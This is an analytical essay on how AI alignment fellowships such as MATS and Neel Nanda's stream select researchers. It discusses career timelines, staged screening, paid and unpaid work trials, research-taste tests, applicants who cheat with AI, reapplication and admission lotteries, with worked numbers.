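| Independent, if found in December 2026 | late 2029 to 2034 | 2028 to 2030 | 2028 to 2029 |

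The short estimates assume that a 16-year-old enters a fellowship at 18 and that a 20-year-old takes time out of a degree. The long estimates assume that both finish their degrees first. A doctorate would add several years. The 30-year-old can already program or do research, and the long estimate allows for a part-time project and one rejection. All the estimates leave out people who never become independent researchers, who are probably the majority.

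People who run or fund this work often expect advanced AI to arrive sooner than that. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of the leading AI companies expected full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. Reed summarises an interview with a research leader who thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years but readily allows for 10 to 20. Shah expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so a full acceleration would come years rather than months after them.

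Suppose that human research is equally likely to stop being useful after three, eight or 15 years. The midpoints of the ranges in the table then give an average of 6.9 years of independent research for somebody found at 30, 6.3 for somebody found at 20, and 4.3 for somebody found at 16. The 16-year-old does over a third less than the 30-year-old. The loss isn't larger because most of the useful years, at every age, come from the longer scenarios.

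If the timeline were certain to be three years, the 16-year-old would contribute nothing. The 20-year-old would contribute about seven months and the 30-year-old 15 months. A field-builder confident of such a short timeline has little reason to recruit teenagers, and not much more to run introductory courses for undergraduates. The same money would do more if it helped experienced people move into the field immediately or freed current researchers to supervise.

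## How can open entry be combined with selective admission?

A programme that is short of supervisors can still let anyone apply, as long as most applicants never take up a supervisor's time. Programmes usually manage this by admitting people in stages. Everyone takes a test that needs few resources to run, those who do well take one that needs more, and only the people left at the end get a mentor. National olympiads and MATS both work this way. MATS starts with written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and leaves interviews to the mentors.

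Screening in stages saves reviewers time only if the quickest test to review comes first. MATS bought a commercial coding test to spare mentors some work, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, but could afford it for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Mentors therefore had to read every application themselves to decide who should take it.

### Successive halving

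Successive halving is a simple form of staged testing that computer scientists use to choose among many candidates, such as settings for a machine-learning system, when every test gives a noisy result. The algorithm tests all the candidates briefly, drops the weaker half, and spends the same total effort testing the rest. Each survivor therefore gets twice as much testing as in the round before. The rounds continue until one candidate is left.

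With 64 applicants and 64 hours of testing per round, everyone gets one hour in the first round. In the second round, 32 people get two hours each, and in the sixth, the last two people get 32 hours each. The whole process takes 384 hours, enough to give every applicant six hours, but the two finalists get a total of 63 hours each.

This works because it takes little testing to see that someone is far behind the best applicant. If a test's errors are independent, halving the gap between two people quadruples the testing needed to tell them apart. The algorithm therefore concentrates testing on the close comparisons.

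People are harder to test than computer settings, though. More testing averages out luck, but it doesn't correct an error that repeats. Someone who writes weak application essays because English is her third language will write weak ones every time, so a later round has to test something different. The algorithm also never goes back to a candidate it has dropped, which is bad for people who start slowly. Early rounds should be lenient because they have the least information and the losses of good candidates compound from round to round.

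### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people apply and 40 of them are strong. (All the numbers in this example are assumptions.) Staff read the applications and pass 600 people, including 28 of the strong ones. Those 600 then do a trial, a five-hour sample of real research, which passes 80% of the strong people and 5% of the rest. The table compares this with skipping the application review and giving all 2,000 people the trial.

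| | Paper screen, then trial | Trial for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 600 | 2,000 |
| Strong people who pass | 22 | 32 |
| Others who pass | 29 | 98 |
| Precision | 44% | 25% |
| Recall | 56% | 80% |

Giving everyone the trial takes 1,400 more trials and finds about ten more strong people. That is roughly one for every 146 extra trials, compared with one for every 27 in the first 600. If the programme paid applicants $30 an hour, the extra trials would cost about $22,000 for each additional strong person, not counting marking time. That looks cheap for a field in which a fellow's stipend and computing budget come to $43,000.

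But the extra trials also pass about 69 people who aren't strong, or seven for each one who is. A programme that admitted everybody who passed would spend over $350,000 on about eight places to get one more strong fellow. If it had only 51 places and drew lots among the 130 people who passed, it would get about 13 strong fellows instead of 22. The paper screen loses some strong applicants, but it also removes many weak ones whom the trial would have passed. So a trial for everyone is worth paying for when it is cheap and a stricter stage follows to sort those who pass.

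Relaxing the paper screen would usually be better than abolishing it. The screen in this example has a validity of about 0.42. If its scores are just as informative lower in the ranking, the 400 applicants just below the cutoff include six or seven strong people, and the trial finds one for every 77 or so applicants tested. Among the bottom 1,000 applicants, it finds one for every 230 or so.

Rocket and colleagues explain why MATS prefers strict admissions: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." In their survey, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would take time from their own projects. Rocket and colleagues accept that a hard application discourages some promising people.

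### Neel Nanda's trial

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, runs his own staged admission process within MATS. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. People of any background may apply. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up of what they learned.

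About 32 people then enter a paid, five-week exploration phase online. For three weeks they study part time and try small projects. They spend the last two weeks full time on a research sprint in pairs, and the results largely decide who continues. Around eight people go on to a 12-week research phase in person, in which Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or about six hours a week in total.

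The numbers were the same for summer 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced about 32 online places from 2 February to 6 March and about eight in-person places from 1 June to 21 August. Selection was slightly less strict in winter 2023–24, with 30 people in the first phase and ten in the second.

Such a long trial is expensive. In 2023–24, trainees with a stipend got $4,800 each, and 15 others took part unpaid because the money ran short. At that rate, 32 trainees would cost about $154,000, or $19,000 for each of the eight who continue. But some of that money also pays for training. In MATS's eighth cohort, five of the people who did not continue with Nanda found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. He reports that the median participant rated the phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable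 as what they would otherwise have done, though only people who wanted to take part gave ratings.

The route admits people whom a credentials screen would probably reject. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in the eighth cohort had little experience of interpretability. His four most recent cohorts, as of 2025, included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and nine people who were doing or had just finished doctorates in machine learning. Nearly all his recent fellows have published at a leading conference. That can't show that the sprint picked the right eight, because those eight also got 12 more weeks of his supervision. Papers by people he didn't take suggest that some of them were able too, and he calls his own assessments "super noisy". Working in pairs adds to the noise, since a good researcher with a weak partner may do poorly in the sprint.

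### Who pays for work trials?

The main objection to work trials is that applicants do a lot of unpaid work. A student with a free week can spend 20 hours on Nanda's task, but a parent with a full-time job may not be able to, so a long first stage can exclude the people an open route should reach. Nanda also warns that the competition in the exploration phase can be very stressful, that most events take place in the evening in Britain, and that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time.

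He tries to make the task worth doing for its own sake, and says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career. Applicants who regretted the time they spent on it are less likely to tell him.

Shorter trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 people did the five-hour task for Anthropic and OpenAI's group of MATS mentors, and only six got offers. Together, the applicants did more than 70 hours of work for every offer.

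The obvious solution is to pay applicants for work tests. MATS offers shortlisted applicants to its residency either an interview or a paid work test, but paying everyone who applies to an open programme would be harder. At $30 an hour, a 12-hour task would cost $360 per applicant, and some people would do the task for the money. A sensible compromise is an unpaid first stage of an hour or two, followed by paid trials for those who pass.

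### Twenty-three trainees and two screens

In summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's central screen. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares the results.

| Central screen | Trainees | Mean central score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9 | 2.87 | 5 (56%) |
| Failed | 14 | 2.12 | 8 (57%) |

Mentors ranked 13 of the trainees, and eight of those 13 had failed the central screen. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* notes that these eight got their rankings mostly through Nanda's own process. He had chosen his trainees for their write-ups and watched them work for five weeks before ranking the ones he wanted. His rankings therefore mostly confirm his own earlier judgement, so they can't independently show that the central screen rejects good researchers.

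MATS concludes the opposite, that the screen correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. That reasoning is circular, because anyone who fails a screen is below its bar, however able they are. MATS also reports the cutoff as 0.00, which can't be right if the people below it scored 2.12 on average.

The two screens clearly favour different people, but the data don't show which selects better researchers. To find out, MATS could ask outside researchers to grade the sprint projects without telling them who passed the central screen or whom Nanda picked. Every trainee does a sprint, so the comparison would include those who failed the central screen. If the central score had a validity of 0.3, MATS would need about 85 trainees, or four groups of this size, to have a good chance of detecting it.

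### Tests of research taste, and cheating

A short test of research judgement is a much cheaper alternative to a five-week trial. In summer 2026, 393 finalists took MATS's research-taste test, in which applicants evaluate a fictional research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* sorts the finalists by result.

| Result | People | Mean score | Ranked by a mentor |
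|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Cheated with AI | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The test predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the central score did among the same people (AUC 0.63 against 0.62). The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03), so a programme that used both should do better than with either alone. However, MATS says mentors disregarded the high scores of people who had cheated, which implies they saw the results. Part of the test's apparent accuracy may therefore come from mentors using it to decide their rankings.

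The test could also be shorter. Its first part predicted rankings as well as the whole test did, and MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* suggests that one part might be enough, since scores on the two parts correlated at 0.64.

Cheating is a more serious problem. The 24 people whom MATS caught misusing AI scored as high on average as the best honest group. Anyone who cheated without getting caught would look like an excellent candidate, and better language models will make such cheating easier.

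Detection software helps a little, but it makes mistakes. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. On the question with the most responses, mentors ranked 5% of the people with a flagged answer and 10% of those without one. The flagged answers may simply have been worse. MATS warns that the detector can wrongly flag people who used AI only to edit their English, which would count against many foreign applicants.

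Nanda avoids the problem of cheating by strongly recommending that applicants use language models. He wants to know how well they would do research with the tools they would have on the job. This makes sense when everyone in the job uses AI, but he then has to work out how much of a good write-up is the applicant's own thinking. A conversation about why they chose one experiment over another would help, as would the two-week sprint. To measure unaided reasoning, a programme has to supervise the test, as MIT does with its MicroMasters exams.

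### Sharing applicants and letting them reapply

Programmes learn a lot about the applicants they nearly admit, but usually make no further use of that information. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list. Another fellowship could consider them without repeating most of the screening. This already happens to some extent, as Anthropic considered some MATS applicants for its own fellowship, and a MATS mentor ranked 29% of the 80 people the Anthropic and OpenAI group rejected after the five-hour task.

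Sharing could do harm if it led programmes to rely on the same judgement. Applying to several fellowships improves someone's odds only because each one decides separately. If they all used one shared score, a person whom that score underrated would be underrated everywhere. Programmes should therefore pass on recommendations and samples of work, with the applicant's consent, but not rejections. Sharing is most useful to programmes that can't fill their places, because it adds nobody to the field when the receiving programme is already full of equally good people.

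Reapplying gives people a second chance at the same programme. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among finalists on the empirical track, they ranked 25.9% and 14.6% respectively.

On the MATS empirical track, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as others to become finalists, and returning finalists were 1.8 times as likely as other finalists to be on a mentor's list. MATS concludes that most of the advantage comes from passing the early stages and that mentors don't see the two groups very differently, but this seems wrong because the advantage was larger at the mentor stage. Returning finalists' central scores were hardly higher than those of other finalists, so mentors apparently saw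 something that the scores didn't measure.

Some repeat applicants had probably improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again. Knowing how far each had got before would help separate the two explanations, but MATS didn't record it. If a selection process finds 56% of strong applicants and its errors are independent, it would find 81% over two attempts. In practice, errors repeat, so the gain is smaller.

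Encouraging people to reapply also has a downside. Mentors ranked none of the other 481 returning applicants, some of whom may have put off other plans to try again. A programme can reduce this harm by telling applicants honestly how close they came. MATS also lets people who applied earlier in 2026 reuse their answers.

### Lotteries for borderline applicants

When a programme can't reliably rank the applicants near its cutoff, it could draw lots. Research funders already do this. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, draws lots among all the small-grant applications it judges good enough. *The Luck of the Draw* describes a narrower lottery at Wellcome, a health research charity. The committee for one fund sorted applications into gold, silver and bronze, gave priority to gold, and drew lots only among the silver.

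A narrow lottery may affect few people. In a Swiss trial described in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, panels drew lots for eight of 134 fellowship applications. Some panel members had doubts at first, but acceptance grew.

The case for lotteries rests on how arbitrary decisions near the cutoff are. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. But Wang's own study of 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference shows that scores contain some information even below the cutoff. If the conference had expanded by 10% by accepting the rejected papers with the highest average scores, those papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn by lot.

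Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, even the worst, so his result is an argument against very wide lotteries but not against drawing lots within a narrow band. He could also find later citations for only about 70% of the papers. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related objection that when funders draw lots among everyone above a minimum standard, a clearly weaker proposal can win while a stronger one loses.

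Wang also tested the idea of a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the others would reject. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery once he accounted for the average score. MATS has something similar to a golden ticket, since one mentor's support can be enough. Unlike a conference reviewer, a MATS mentor is also choosing someone to work with, but a second opinion would probably still improve the choice.

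A lottery can change who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, and that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with the academy's other fellowships and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. People who expect reviewers to overlook them may be more willing to enter a draw. The academy doesn't yet know how good the research is. More applicants also mean more assessment work and lower odds for each applicant.

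A small lottery would only slightly lower the average ability of an alignment fellowship's intake. Suppose a programme with 1,000 applicants and 100 places uses a screen with a validity of 0.35. It fills 80 places by score and the other 20 by lottery from the next 60 applicants. On average, the 20 winners would be only about 0.04 standard deviations less able than the 20 people the programme would otherwise have taken.

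In return, the programme would get a randomised trial, because each round's lottery would admit 20 people and turn away 40. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who later work in the field would require about 120 winners and 240 losers, or six rounds. At three rounds a year, that would take two years plus the follow-up.

Mentors want to choose whom they work with, so the draw would have to be among people the same mentor considers equally good. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also warns that lotteries may damage trust and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide. However, the British Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants accepted the outcome of a draw more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

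A selector can also use the borderline group to balance a cohort. When MATS chose mentors in one round, it accepted those rated at least 7 out of 10 and picked some of those rated between 5 and 7 to make its research more varied. Choosing this way gives up the randomised comparison, but it is a good use of places when the selector can't tell the candidates apart by their scores.

### Inviting people who would not apply

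All these designs start with people who apply. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and in its call for winter 2027 it asks readers to pass the call on to strong candidates. But the call appeared on a forum where AI safety is a regular topic, and in its early years MATS aimed advertising at AI safety student groups. Both methods mostly reach people who have already heard of the field. Some people know about a programme but don't apply because they assume they have no chance. MATS tells them that several past fellows applied without strong expectations and got in.

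A programme could instead invite particular people straight to a trial, without the paper screen. In the worked example, testing all the rejected applicants takes 146 trials for each strong person found. Inviting outsiders would find more strong people in the same number of trials if more than about one in 117 of those who accepted were strong. Students near the top of a hard machine-learning course, or medalists from the mathematics and informatics olympiads, could plausibly exceed that rate.

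Most people who are invited won't be admitted, but they may take the invitation as a sign that they are likely to get in. The programme should tell them the odds and pay them for the trial. Some will also be less interested in alignment than people who applied unprompted, so the trial should use a real research problem to let them find out whether they like the work.

If organisers invite only people they have met or heard praised, they will bring back the favouritism that open entry should reduce. Inviting people who reach a fixed exam mark is safer. This still favours those who had access to the course or contest, so the programme needs to keep its ordinary application open to everyone else.
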